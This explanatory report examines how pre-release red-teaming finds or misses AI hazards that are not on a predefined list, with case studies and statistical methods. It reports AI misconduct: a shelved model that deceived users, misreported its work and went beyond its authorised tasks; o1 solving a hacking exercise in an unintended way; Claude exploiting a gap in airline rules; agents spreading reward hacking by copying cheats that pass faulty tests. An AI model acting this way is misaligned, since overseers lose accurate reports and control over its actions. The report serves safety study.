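Alignment results did stop a release later that month. On 28 September, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and telling users about its work.

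The model was better in other ways. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, Jain said it was less prone to "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task becomes hard. Users would presumably have welcomed a more persistent model, and in April 2025 OpenAI had let signs that users liked a model outweigh doubts about its behaviour. This time it cancelled the launch because of the model's behaviour, including deception, which it had mostly just tracked in 2025.

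The circumstances may have made that decision easier. According to the Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, it followed months of scrutiny, including over the Hugging Face break-in and another model's access to an Australian health database. The week before, OpenAI had said it would temporarily stop training its top models on tasks that involve external tools. It had also released GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, so customers already had a very capable model.

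Jain also had measurements to cite. The Free Press Journal reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, but doesn't identify them. OpenAI was already testing for deception and for agents that exceed their authority when it released GPT-6 Astra. The press accounts don't mention hands-on testers' impressions, so it is unclear whether OpenAI would now hold back a model because experienced staff thought it felt slightly off.

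## Unlisted hazards that testing found and missed

Models from more than one developer, including OpenAI, have behaved in ways that no release test covered, though testers have sometimes caught such behaviour in time. Five cases are easiest to compare by what the developer asked testers to do, what appeared, which kind of new finding it was, and what changed afterwards.

| Case | What the developer asked testers to do | What appeared | Kind of finding | What changed |
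|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 (2023) | Probe areas including weapons, misinformation, sexual images and bias | Innocent wording that produced banned images | New trigger for a listed hazard | A filter that checks the finished image |
| GPT-4o's voice (2024) | Explore speech and look for new risks | The model sometimes imitated its user | Unlisted hazard, close to impersonation | Preset voices and a detector |
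| Bing Chat (2023) | Look for new risks | Hostile or erratic replies in long chats | Unlisted hazard, or a new trigger if hostility counts as harmful content | A limit on the length of chats |
| Emotional reliance and delusions (2024 and 2025) | Consider anthropomorphism, among many other subjects | Some users grew attached to the model, and it sometimes affirmed delusions | Attachment was on the testers' list, but neither problem had a release test | New tests in October 2025 |
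| Grok's images (2025 and 2026) | Unclear, because xAI's framework covers other hazards | Sexualised pictures of real people | Outside the framework, but against xAI's own usage policy | Limits on editing photographs of real people |

These cases can't show how often testing works, because the sample is biased. Developers choose which successful finds to publish. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), for example, describes the risks it covers as "illustrative, and non-exhaustive". Misses mostly become public because they have harmed or upset someone. The sample therefore omits hazards that developers found but did not disclose, and harms that nobody has traced to a model. OpenAI also appears more often than its rivals, partly because it has published so much about its testing.

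All three misses in the table involved hazards that someone had already noticed. Users had complained about Bing's hostility months before the launch, and OpenAI had written about emotional attachment in 2024 and tested an image generator for sexual content and pictures of public figures in 2023. GPT-4o's imitation of voices comes closest to a hazard that nobody had foreseen, and testers caught it. Red-teamers may be good at finding unforeseen hazards, but sampling bias is at least as good an explanation, because a hazard that nobody has imagined and no tester has found can't enter a list like this until it does visible harm.

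### Visual synonyms in DALL·E

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) gives four examples of the risks the company considered when it designed the red-teaming: weapons, misinformation, sexual images (including unrequested ones), and bias. The company did not intend the exercise to cover every possible risk. Testers used the model both through ChatGPT and directly.

Testing found that early versions of DALL·E 3 were vulnerable to visual synonyms, such as "red liquid" for blood. The hazard was already listed, and the way of triggering it wasn't entirely new either, since Ahmad and colleagues trace the same trick to the testing of an earlier DALL·E system. The fix for that system evidently didn't protect early versions of DALL·E 3.

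The trick works because a filter on requests checks only the words. OpenAI therefore built a classifier, a program that sorts images into acceptable and unacceptable, and ran it on every finished picture. At first it often missed images that were offensive only in a small area. Staff made training examples by replacing a fifth of a harmless picture with part of a sexual one. They also pasted harmless patches into other pictures, so that the classifier would learn to judge a patch's content and not just detect its presence. On a set of 64 difficult images, the first version caught one and the final version caught 50.

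Even without an attacker, ordinary requests, including one for a person enjoying a picnic, occasionally produced suggestive images, most noticeably of women. OpenAI had already included "unsolicited racy imagery" among the risks for testers to consider, which shows that a predefined list can cover harm to ordinary users if someone thinks to include it. OpenAI responded by having the system generate a flagged image again while steering away from sexual content, and the rate fell to 0.7% on prompts chosen to provoke the problem.

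OpenAI also gave an early version to a small number of users and analysed more than 100,000 of their requests. The model sometimes drew public figures whom the user had not named. Red-teamers had already noticed this, so in this case the trial mainly confirmed their finding and showed how common the problem was.

### GPT-4o's imitation of its users

OpenAI gave the GPT-4o testers a much more open brief. From early March to late June 2024, it asked them to explore what the model could do, assess new risks and test safeguards as staff developed them, with particular attention to speech. The work had four phases:

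| Phase | Testers | What they used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early versions, one exchange at a time |
| 2 | 30 | Versions with some safeguards, in short and longer conversations |
| 3 | 65 | Later versions with better safeguards, in longer conversations |
| 4 | 65 | Near-final versions in the iPhone app, speaking in real time |

The testers covered many subjects, including fraud and impersonation, privacy, bias and false information. OpenAI had already identified the risk of voice cloning with Voice Engine, its synthetic speech tool. Someone could upload a recording of another person and have the model speak in that voice.

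The unprompted voice imitation that testers heard in rare cases is harder to classify. OpenAI filed it with deliberate cloning under "unauthorized voice generation", but it is better seen as an unlisted hazard closely related to a listed one than as a new pathway within a listed category. The listed harm was fraud, and a model that imitates a user to that same user isn't defrauding anyone. Ahmad and colleagues hint at this when they connect the behaviour with fraud but also discuss it as a matter of user experience, since people expect an assistant to keep its assigned voice.

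To keep the model to its preset voices, OpenAI trained it on examples that used only those voices and added a classifier that ends the conversation if the voice changes. In the company's internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful change. About 4% of its alarms were false in English, and 5% in other languages. OpenAI acknowledges that the model can still slip into another voice.

Several things helped the testers here. OpenAI was introducing a new medium, had told people to explore it, and kept adding testers as the model improved. A tester also needs no training to notice their own voice coming back, and a short recording is enough to convince an engineer that it happened. The right behaviour was easy to define too, because the app had a fixed set of voices.

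Testers also found that background noise, echoes and interruptions sometimes weakened the model's safeguards, which gave attackers new ways to elicit content that OpenAI had already banned. They worried, too, that conspiracy theories might be more persuasive when the model read them aloud with feeling. OpenAI released the model even though it listed both among the problems for which its safeguards were new or still in development.

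### Surprises in tests built for something else

Testers can also discover a new behaviour while measuring something unrelated, as METR did when it found models cheating on its tasks. In 2024, OpenAI's o1 model completed a hacking exercise in a way the exercise's designers had not intended, and OpenAI described the incident in the model's system card.

For the Claude Opus 4 system card of May 2025, Anthropic staff let two copies of the model talk to each other with no particular task, as part of a study of whether the model might have welfare. The conversations tended to drift towards gratitude and spiritual themes, as did some tests meant to reveal harmful behaviour. No developer would have listed this drift as a hazard, and it may not be one. But it showed that a long conversation can lead a model to behaviour that couldn't be predicted from the opening prompt. Anthropic's automated auditing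 software has since scored models for spiritual behaviour.

In a customer service test in November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 played an airline's agent under rules that barred changes to the cheapest tickets. The model's solution was to upgrade the passenger to a better cabin first and then change the flight. The test scored this as a failure because its designers hadn't thought of that solution. From the score alone, this looked like an ordinary mistake, but the transcript showed that the model had found a gap in its instructions. Finding such gaps is welcome when a passenger needs a different flight, but less so when the instructions are there to limit what the model may do. In that setting, the behavior falls under loss of control, which Anthropic already tests for, although this example came from a test of customer service.

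### Bing Chat's long conversations

Microsoft launched the chat version of its Bing search engine in February 2023, using an early version of GPT-4. Within days, users were publishing conversations in which the chatbot became hostile or strange. By its own accounts, Microsoft had searched fairly broadly for problems before the launch.

The work began with the open-ended testing of the raw model in 2022. In Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers with Hanna Wallach*, a podcast interview, Wallach recalls that this first evaluation was a quick starting point, not a full assessment. It found new problems as well as some from GPT-3 that had persisted or grown worse. The problems included stereotyping, false statements and highly persuasive language. Microsoft then tested the chatbot itself. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), a team from several disciplines red-teamed it over numerous rounds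 before the public preview, while other testers used it without trying to attack it. Microsoft says elsewhere that dozens of specialists spent hundreds of hours probing for new security and ethical risks, so on paper the testers had plenty of room to look for unlisted hazards.

The measurements were more specific. Microsoft developed scores for jailbreaks, harmful content and answers that the search results didn't support. Wallach, who led the research on harmful content, says her team produced some of the test questions by starting with types of harm from social science and linguistics, such as stereotyping or demeaning a group. They wrote sentences with blanks, then filled the blanks with the names of different groups and with hostile claims. GPT-4 judged the answers, using guidelines that the team had first written for human experts. These questions carefully test whether a chatbot will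 insult a group when a user invites it to, but not whether it will become hostile to the user, which it can do without mentioning any group.

A little over a week after the launch, Microsoft reported in *The new Bing & Edge* that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive or be provoked into an unsuitable tone. The company thought that the model had trouble identifying which question it was answering in long sessions, and that it tended to copy the user's tone. Some people had chatted for two hours. Microsoft had not fully foreseen that people would use a search engine for entertainment and general exploration.

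That admission is about how people would use the product and doesn't establish how Microsoft tested it. Microsoft knew that conversations would have many turns, and it built software that simulated them by playing the user. Microsoft doesn't say how long these conversations were, or how long the human testers' conversations were. They may have been short, or some may have been long without producing the behaviour, or testers may have seen the behaviour and thought it unimportant.

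There is better evidence that warnings had reached the company. *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* (Matsakis, 2023) reports that the chatbot told a user during a trial in India in 2022 that she was "irrelevant and doomed". The user described this on a Microsoft forum. The Star's *Microsoft was tuning AI months before disturbing responses arose* (2023) dates such complaints to November and reports that Microsoft spent months adjusting its models in response. So the company already knew about the hostile tone when it launched, but it seems to have learned from the preview how much the length of a conversation mattered.

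Ordinary users had already found the problem with Bing, and Microsoft had tried to fix it. Either the fix didn't work well enough or the company didn't check it under the conditions that brought the behaviour back. Testing each new version for the behaviour users had complained about might have helped, but a longer list of hazards would not obviously have done so.

Whether the chatbot's behaviour was a listed hazard depends on what Microsoft meant by harmful content. If the term included abuse of the user, a long conversation was a new trigger for a listed hazard, and an unusual one because it needed no special technique. If the term covered only the subjects Microsoft names as examples, such as violence, self-harm and hateful speech, belittling someone falls outside it. Microsoft at first seemed to treat the behaviour as the result of provocation, telling users that the problem took "a lot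 of prompting" and that most of them would never see it.

Microsoft quickly began to limit the number of exchanges in each session, and by April it was calling the problem "conversational drift". The limit probably prevented many bad conversations by ending them early, but it did not necessarily make the model better at long ones. Session limits also work less well for a chatbot that remembers its users, because earlier sessions can affect the next one. In 2025, OpenAI found that memory sometimes made the effects of sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that this happened generally.

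Microsoft defended its preview as a form of testing. It had opened the service to selected users in more than 169 countries and argued that it could not develop such a product only in the laboratory. The preview revealed in a week what months of work had not settled, but the users who found the problem were also the ones it affected. Overall ratings would not have revealed it, since 71% of the ratings for Bing's AI-written answers were positive that same week.

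### Emotional reliance and delusions

During the GPT-4o red-teaming that caught the voice problem, and in internal trials, OpenAI also noticed an early sign of emotional reliance when people spoke to the model as though they had formed a bond with it. One said, "This is our last day together." Testers had covered anthropomorphism, the habit of treating a machine as a person, and OpenAI cited existing research on attachment to AI. The company had therefore considered the hazard and seen a hint of it before publishing the system card in August 2024.

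OpenAI judged these remarks harmless in themselves but said it needed to study how such effects developed over longer periods and among more varied users. It also foresaw that a model able to remember personal details could encourage dependence. It did not add a test for attachment, in contrast to its response to the voice problem, which was observed in the same period of testing. An engineer can check a recording against a list of approved voices, but there is no comparable standard for attachment, which may take months to do any damage.

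Persuasion, which OpenAI still tracked as a risk category in 2024, was close to this hazard but did not cover it. Under that category, the company tested whether GPT-4o could change people's political views. In a study with more than 3,800 people in the United States, conversations with the voice model shifted opinions about 65% as much as conversations with another person. OpenAI rated the voice version low risk and the text version just inside medium. These were reasonable tests of political persuasion, but a low score on them does not rule out the risk that a lonely person may come to talk only to the model.

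It took OpenAI 14 months to get from the published observation to a release test:

| Date | State of OpenAI's work |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | It reports signs of attachment to GPT-4o and plans further study |
| May 2025 | It is researching emotional reliance, but not as part of the release process |
| August 2025 | It launches GPT-5 while its tests for emotional dependency are still in development |
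| October 2025 | It publishes tests for emotional reliance and for mental health emergencies |
| November 2025 | It includes both in the checks before the release of GPT-5.1 |

Part of the reason was that OpenAI had misjudged how people used ChatGPT. In May 2025, after the sycophancy episode, the company wrote that it had come to realise how many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and that this had not been a primary focus. According to OpenAI, by August it was consulting clinicians about what counted as a worrying conversation, but it did not yet have a benchmark it considered reliable.

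The October tests showed what the release process had been missing. OpenAI ran them on the version of GPT-5's default model in use in August, before the tests existed. In difficult conversations about emotional reliance, the model avoided a prohibited reply 50.7% of the time. In conversations where the user showed signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, it did so only 27.3% of the time. These were the model's two lowest scores across the 13 areas for which OpenAI published results. The next lowest was 65.3%, for threatening harassment.

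Some of that gap arises because OpenAI builds tests from its models' failures, so a new test tends to start with a low score, while models have had longer to improve on the old ones. The figures also don't describe everyday use, where such conversations are rare. Still, OpenAI had released a model that did badly on hard cases in both areas, and it had no score that would have shown this before release.

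Even a rare problem can affect many people when a product has as many users as ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% show signs of heightened attachment to it. With the 500 million weekly users that OpenAI had reported that spring, those shares would come to about 350,000 and 750,000 people. The estimates are rough because, as OpenAI points out, a detector for something this uncommon will raise many false alarms, and a small change in method can alter the total considerably. They also do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's symptoms, since some people in any large population are unwell.

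To write the tests, OpenAI first had to define a bad reply. It wrote detailed guides to the different kinds of conversation and had outside specialists review them. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and family doctors wrote ideal answers, rated replies or advised on the approach. When they rated the same reply, they agreed only 71 to 77% of the time. That helps explain why the tests took so long, because a company can't easily score a model against a standard that doctors disagree on. It's a weaker excuse for having no test at all, because the clinicians still agreed on about three-quarters of the replies, and OpenAI could have measured those much sooner.

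After an update on 3 October, the model's scores rose sharply, to 97.6% for emotional reliance and 92.6% for mental health. OpenAI had trained the new version using the same guides that underlie the tests, so these scores may be somewhat inflated. The clinicians judged that the new model gave 39% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o in hard conversations about mental health, and 42% fewer in those about emotional reliance. Their figures use a different baseline, so they don't conflict with the automated scores, but they leave more room for problems that the automated tests might miss.

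The new tests also have gaps. OpenAI began with psychosis and mania because these emergencies are relatively common and their symptoms are intense, and it already had tests for suicide and self-harm. Its definition of emotional reliance focuses on users whose attachment to the model interferes with their relationships, duties or well-being. Someone who slowly loses confidence in their own judgement, but keeps their friends and job, might not fit the descriptions of psychosis and mania or of emotional reliance. The test settings also limit the results. In August 2026, OpenAI ran its mental health tests at the models' lowest reasoning settings, which account for most use.

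OpenAI listed attachment among the subjects that GPT-4o's testers covered, but it didn't list delusions, so a tester could have thought them out of scope. Researchers knew of both hazards before they appeared in OpenAI's tests. In a 2023 journal editorial, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard had asked whether chatbots might cause delusions in people prone to psychosis.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight state attorneys general sued in October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe when it was not, and some of their claims concern users whose delusions it allegedly encouraged. OpenAI points to its protections for younger users. The states' claims are so far only allegations, not evidence of what OpenAI tested. But if the cases lead to the release of internal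 records, outsiders may learn whether testers reported more than the system cards mention.

### Grok's images of real people

xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, published a *Risk Management Framework* in August 2025. It deals with malicious use, chiefly help with CBRN weapons and cyberattacks, and with loss of control. Sexual images of real people are not among its categories. That same month, Jess Weatherbed of The Verge reported that Grok's new video tool had produced topless footage of a famous singer, without a request for nudity, when she used a setting called "spicy". Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X had Grok alter photographs of women, and in some cases children, to make them look undressed or sexualised. After an international outcry, xAI restricted the editing of pictures of real people in revealing clothing.

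Developers had foreseen this hazard. In 2023, OpenAI tested DALL·E 3 separately for sexual images and for pictures of public figures, and built filters for both. xAI's usage policy banned pornographic depictions of real people before the scandal, just as OpenAI had a rule against sycophancy before the GPT-4o scandal.

A hazard's absence from a company's safety framework doesn't prove that the company failed to test for it. Neither xAI's framework nor OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks sexual images, but OpenAI's testers looked for them under the company's ordinary content policies. xAI may have tested its image tools thoroughly and released them regardless, or it may have tested them very little.

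The "spicy" setting makes it less likely that testing alone was at fault. xAI would have expected the setting to produce sexual content, so a tester who reported some would not have told the company anything new. It would have been more useful to report that the tool produced such images of real people without a request for nudity. Weatherbed came across this soon after the tool's launch, while using it as any customer could.

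## How a list limits what a search can find

For an unlisted hazard to be addressed before a model's release, the model has to show the behaviour during testing, someone has to notice it, someone has to record it, and the developer has to act on the record. In the cases above, this process failed at different steps. OpenAI recorded people's attachment to GPT-4o but was slow to act on it, while its staff's concern about sycophancy may never have reached the people who decided on the April 2025 launch.

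A predefined list can lower the odds of finding an unlisted risk at every step of red-teaming. It affects which tasks the model gets, what testers watch for, which boxes appear on the reporting form and which policies staff use to sort the reports.

### How often the hazard occurs in testing

Suppose a model shows a harmful behaviour in a proportion *p* of test sessions, and the sessions are independent. The chance that the behaviour doesn't occur in a given session is 1 − *p*, so the chance that it doesn't occur in any of *m* sessions is (1 − *p*)ᵐ. The chance that it occurs at least once is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ.

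In an invented example, a model encourages a delusion in one test session in 500, and the testers hold 300 sessions. The chance that they see the behavior at least once is 1 − (499/500)³⁰⁰, or about 45%. If noticing it, recording it and acting on it each have a 50% chance, the hazard leads to action about 6% of the time.

| Sessions | Chance of each later step | Chance that the hazard occurs | Chance that it leads to action |
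|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 50% | 45% | 6% |
| 1,500 | 50% | 95% | 12% |
| 300 | 80% | 45% | 23% |

Holding five times as many sessions only doubles the chance of action. That chance can't exceed 12.5%, however many sessions are held, while each later step has a 50% chance of success. Making those steps more reliable helps more, and may cost less than holding 1,200 extra sessions.

This arithmetic is crude. Testers have three chances to notice a behaviour that turns up three times, and they often try to reproduce anything odd they see. Deliberate attacks can also make failures far more common than in ordinary use.

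For an unlisted hazard, though, the rate in testing may well be lower than in ordinary use. If testers are a tenth as likely as users to have the kind of conversation that leads to delusions, a rate of one in 500 among users becomes one in 5,000 among testers. The chance of seeing the behaviour in 300 sessions then falls from 45% to about 6%. If the test conditions rule the behaviour out altogether, as a multiple-choice virology test rules out drawing someone into a delusion, the rate is zero and more sessions don't help.

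### Cheating that spreads between agents

A behaviour that needs several AI agents can't occur in a test of one agent. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with about 20,000 agents, on one such behaviour, the spread of reward hacking between agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded.

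Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task as specified. Some agents cheated anyway, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer whenever it encountered the faulty test. Agents in teams could also open a file showing their teammates' submitted code, usually labeled as accepted or rejected by an automatic check.

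In the first experiment, 7% of the agents working alone cheated. In teams, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. Rejecting the cheat helped only partly. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the file cheated too.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours without any labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. When honest agents posted no warnings, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

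A developer that tested these agents one at a time would have found some cheating, and perhaps a lot, because 30 of 68 lone agents cheated when told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. But *p* was zero for the spread of cheating from one agent to another, because a test of a single agent cannot show it.

The result depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, but most of the agents in the study ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they don't show how often cheating starts to spread in real work. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* provides some evidence that this happens. It describes a case in which bad behaviour seems to have spread through a large group of agents that shared a message board. The strength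 of the effect is unclear, since agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat.

Several of Vaid's experiments created the missing condition without live teammates, using only a file with a cheat planted in it. A developer could easily add such a file to its existing tests, and Vaid recommends that evaluations let agents see one another's graded work. But someone would first have to suspect that a teammate's work might affect an agent's behavior.

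### What people notice while looking for something else

When a hazard does occur, the tester is usually busy with another task. People who are concentrating on one thing can fail to notice a visible but unexpected object, which psychologists call "inattentional blindness". *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024), a review of the field, describes the best-known medical example, a 2013 experiment by Trafton Drew and colleagues. Drew's team asked 24 radiologists to search five sets of lung scans for nodules, which are small abnormal growths. The last set contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty radiologists missed it, although eye tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked straight at it. All 25 participants without medical training missed it too.

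A gorilla has no medical meaning, so that result may have little bearing on real dangers. In *The invisible breast cancer*, Williams, Carrigan and colleagues (2020) used abnormalities that a radiologist ought to report. Fifty radiologists looked for lung nodules in seven chest scans, the last of which also showed a breast mass 9.1 cm across and swollen lymph nodes. Of these radiologists, 66% missed the mass and 30% missed the lymph nodes. When another 30 radiologists looked for a broader range of abnormalities, only 3% missed the mass and 10% the lymph nodes, according to the summary in Physician's Weekly. Experience did not predict who would notice the abnormalities.

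Lavender and Greer explain that the more successful radiologists were working from a list of six options, so the experiment is evidence for using a longer list rather than no list. A biology tester might likewise be much more likely to notice a model encouraging delusions if the brief mentioned that possibility. The experiment doesn't show whether people would notice a hazard that was missing from the longer list too.

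In a study that comes closer to testing free observation, Hults and colleagues showed 73 surgeons and trainees a video of an operation in which someone had left a swab at the edge of the picture and a suture in the centre. Of those who had to count the movements of two instruments, 8% noticed the swab, compared with 47% of those who simply watched. Counting made people less likely to notice the swab but not the suture, which about 90% of each group noticed.

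Other results in the review show no such drawback. In one study, researchers told radiologists that abdominal scans came from either liver donors or kidney donors, which gave them a reason to concentrate on one organ. The radiologists searched that organ more thoroughly, but found no more of the abnormalities in it than in the other. Overall, they found 44% of the abnormalities. Hults and colleagues point out that radiologists routinely watch for incidental findings, so they may have been checking both organs anyway. Red-teamers might benefit from a similar habit, but a developer would have to ask for it and accept reports outside the brief.

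Searching without a named target also makes known problems easier to miss. In a study of brain scans from 60 patients with known lesions, specialists doing a routine reading missed lesions in 21 patients. Two radiologists told to look for that type of lesion found at least one in about 55 of the 60 patients, on average. A developer whose virologists worked without the list would probably miss more of the biological dangers it already knows about.

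Hiring more experienced testers may not solve the problem. In a simulated traffic stop, 58% of police trainees failed to notice a gun on the dashboard, compared with 33% of experienced officers. But experience made little difference in most of the medical studies, and *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* reports that expertise can increase inattentional blindness. Hults and colleagues suggest having people with different expectations or goals review the same material. In red-teaming, a psychiatrist could read the transcripts that a virologist has already marked for biological risk.

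All this evidence comes from scenes and images. Hults and colleagues also warn that many of the medical studies don't separate inattentional blindness from other reasons people miss things. The cause matters less to a developer, because the hazard goes unreported either way. Hazards may be easier to spot in chat transcripts because testers can reread them, or harder because a delusion can build up over many replies without any single reply looking strange.

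### Comparisons of free and guided testing

Software engineers have long argued about whether testers should follow prewritten scripts or explore a program as they see fit. Juha Itkonen, Mika Mäntylä and Casper Lassenius compared the two approaches in a controlled experiment with students, and Itkonen and Mäntylä later repeated it. Exploration did not reveal significantly more defects in either experiment, but it saved the time needed to write test cases and led to fewer false reports.

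These experiments compare ways of finding faults that a tester would recognise as faults. They are good evidence that freedom alone doesn't make people find more, but weak evidence about hazards nobody has yet classed as faults. In practice, testers can also have different degrees of freedom. For *Exploratory Testing* (2017), which draws on focus groups at four Swedish companies, experienced testers rewrote an existing test case at several levels of exploration.

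No published experiment seems to have given some human red-teamers a list of hazards, given others none, and compared the variety of what they found. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) come closest in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. They took five sets of instructions from real exercises with human testers and had a language model rewrite each set to name physical harm, psychological harm or harm to people's autonomy, at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the broadest instructions named only "physical harm", while the narrowest emphasised step-by-step instructions for making the poison ricin. An attacking model then used the resulting 45 sets of instructions against five target models, one of which was a copy of the attacker, and produced 20,812 usable results.

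| Harm named in the instructions | Broadest | Middle | Narrowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All three | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

Broad instructions produced the highest share of successful attacks for two of the harms, partly because a well-guarded model refused explicit requests about ricin but answered vaguer ones. The narrowest instructions did best for psychological harm, so giving the attacker more freedom did not steadily raise the success rate.

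The experiment also doesn't settle the main question, because the attackers were software, every set of instructions named a harm, and the score measured how often attacks worked, not how many kinds of problem they exposed. Its most relevant result is that naming a different harm typically changed the odds of a successful attack by a factor of 1.24, nearly as much as switching to a different target model (1.31). Feffer and colleagues conclude that an exercise can't rule out harms that its instructions didn't cover.

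There is also a case for making lists more detailed. *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) found that most of the 148 test cases about self-harm it examined in BeaverTails, a dataset built without a detailed list, concerned the same few behaviours. Its own prompts, about 10,000 that software generated evenly from a detailed list, covered many more. People choosing for themselves may well keep returning to familiar examples. But BeaverTails was far smaller, and the comparison used that same detailed list to judge both collections, so it could not count anything in BeaverTails that the list had left out.

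Measures of coverage often leave out hazards that aren't on a predefined list. The automated system in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) is scored on how many of six threat categories it triggers, so it can get a full score while missing every hazard outside those six. In the interviews for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, practitioners who worked from a list rarely questioned whether it was complete.

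### Estimating what remains unseen

A team can estimate how much its search has left to find without knowing what is missing. The same search probably has few new types of problem left to find if nearly every type so far has turned up many times, and more if many types have turned up only once. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, puts the chance that the next finding will be of a new type at roughly f₁/n, where n is the number of findings so far and f₁ is the number of types seen exactly once. If a team has 400 findings and 28 types have appeared only once, the estimate is 28/400, or 7%.

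This works because, if someone read the 400 findings in random order, the last one would be of a new type only if no other finding shared its type. That is true of 28 of the 400, so the last finding has a 7% chance of being of a new type. The next finding from the same search should have about the same chance.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the estimate to fuzzing, in which software feeds a program huge numbers of semi-random inputs. The program was a widely used image library, and each type was a different path through its code. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the fuzzer had seen 447 paths only once, so the estimated chance that the next input would reveal a new path was about seven in a million. After 24 hours it was 0.8 in a million. The time since the last discovery was 18 minutes at the 12-hour mark but 31 seconds at the 24-hour mark, so a tester relying on that measure might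 have wrongly concluded that the search was speeding up.

Red-teamers have far fewer findings, so their estimates are rougher. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a mathematical guarantee that, with 400 findings and 95% confidence, the estimate is within about 26 percentage points of the true figure. The actual error will usually be much smaller, but guaranteeing an error below five points would take about 10,000 findings.

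A team that re-estimates the chance of finding a new type of failure every day, and stops as soon as the estimate looks low, may be stopping because of a lucky streak. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, solve this with an imaginary gambler who bets that the chance of a new type in the next session is below some limit, such as 10%. The gambler wins a little money after each session without a new type and loses a lot when one appears. If the true chance is 10% or more, the bets are at best fair, so the gambler is unlikely ever to have 20 times the starting sum. If the gambler reaches that sum, the team can stop with 95% confidence that the chance is below 10%.

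Li and colleagues tried this on records of about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, after sorting the failures into 538 types. Reaching the 10% limit took 3,045 sessions on average, ten times as many as in the invented example above. The method also ignores severity, so a new way to misname a file counts as much as a new way to delete a company's database.

Both methods estimate only what the same search would find if it continued. Böhme notes that the fuzzing estimates hold only for inputs the fuzzer can generate. Li and colleagues allow the tests to differ from real use, but only if the team knows by how much and the tests cover everything users do. Suppose the 400 findings came from biologists probing for weapons risks. The 7% would then be the chance that their next finding was of a new type, and it would not measure what lonely users might encounter. A team testing Vaid's agents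 one at a time could bring its estimate close to zero without seeing cheating spread.

The reporting form can make the estimate useless even for the search it describes. Suppose the form has 12 categories and no box for anything else. The 400 findings then average 33 to a category, and probably no category has just one. The 28 single sightings are still among the findings, but the team has filed each under the nearest category, so f₁ and the estimate are both zero. The team would wrongly conclude that it had found everything, because the form doesn't show which findings were seen only once.

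Sorting findings after the test can avoid this, depending on how finely the team sorts them. One practitioner in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* fixed 22 categories before testing began, while another grouped the conversations into six types of risk afterwards. Grouping afterwards leaves room for a type nobody expected, but six broad groups would also combine most single sightings with other findings. If the team instead counts every rewording of a jailbreak as its own type, nearly everything is a single sighting and the estimate approaches 100%. To learn about unlisted hazards, a team would need to keep the testers' own descriptions and sort them by the harm involved, counting a new jailbreak for a known harm as a repeat.

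## Methods that search without a fixed list

A developer that doubts its list of risk categories can make its search more open-ended by letting testers choose their own subjects, paying for reports of new flaws, having software try thousands of situations, or studying how people use the model. Someone still has to decide what to look for, but at a different stage in each method.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Where a list returns |
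|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended session | A model and people from many fields | Reports of anything that seemed wrong | The choice of people, and the sorting of their reports |
| Public contest | A model, a prize and rules | Descriptions of flaws, with evidence | The rules and the jury |
| Automated auditor | Short descriptions of situations | Transcripts with scores | The situations and the scores |
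| Investigator agent | A description of one behaviour | Prompts that produce it | The description |
| Variety-seeking attacker | A goal, and a reward for unfamiliar attacks | Many different attacks | The goal |
| Grouping of real use | Users' conversations | Groups of similar conversations | The choice of which groups to investigate |
| Red cell | A few people with time to think | Imagined threats | The choice of which threats to test |

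### Open-ended sessions and close reading

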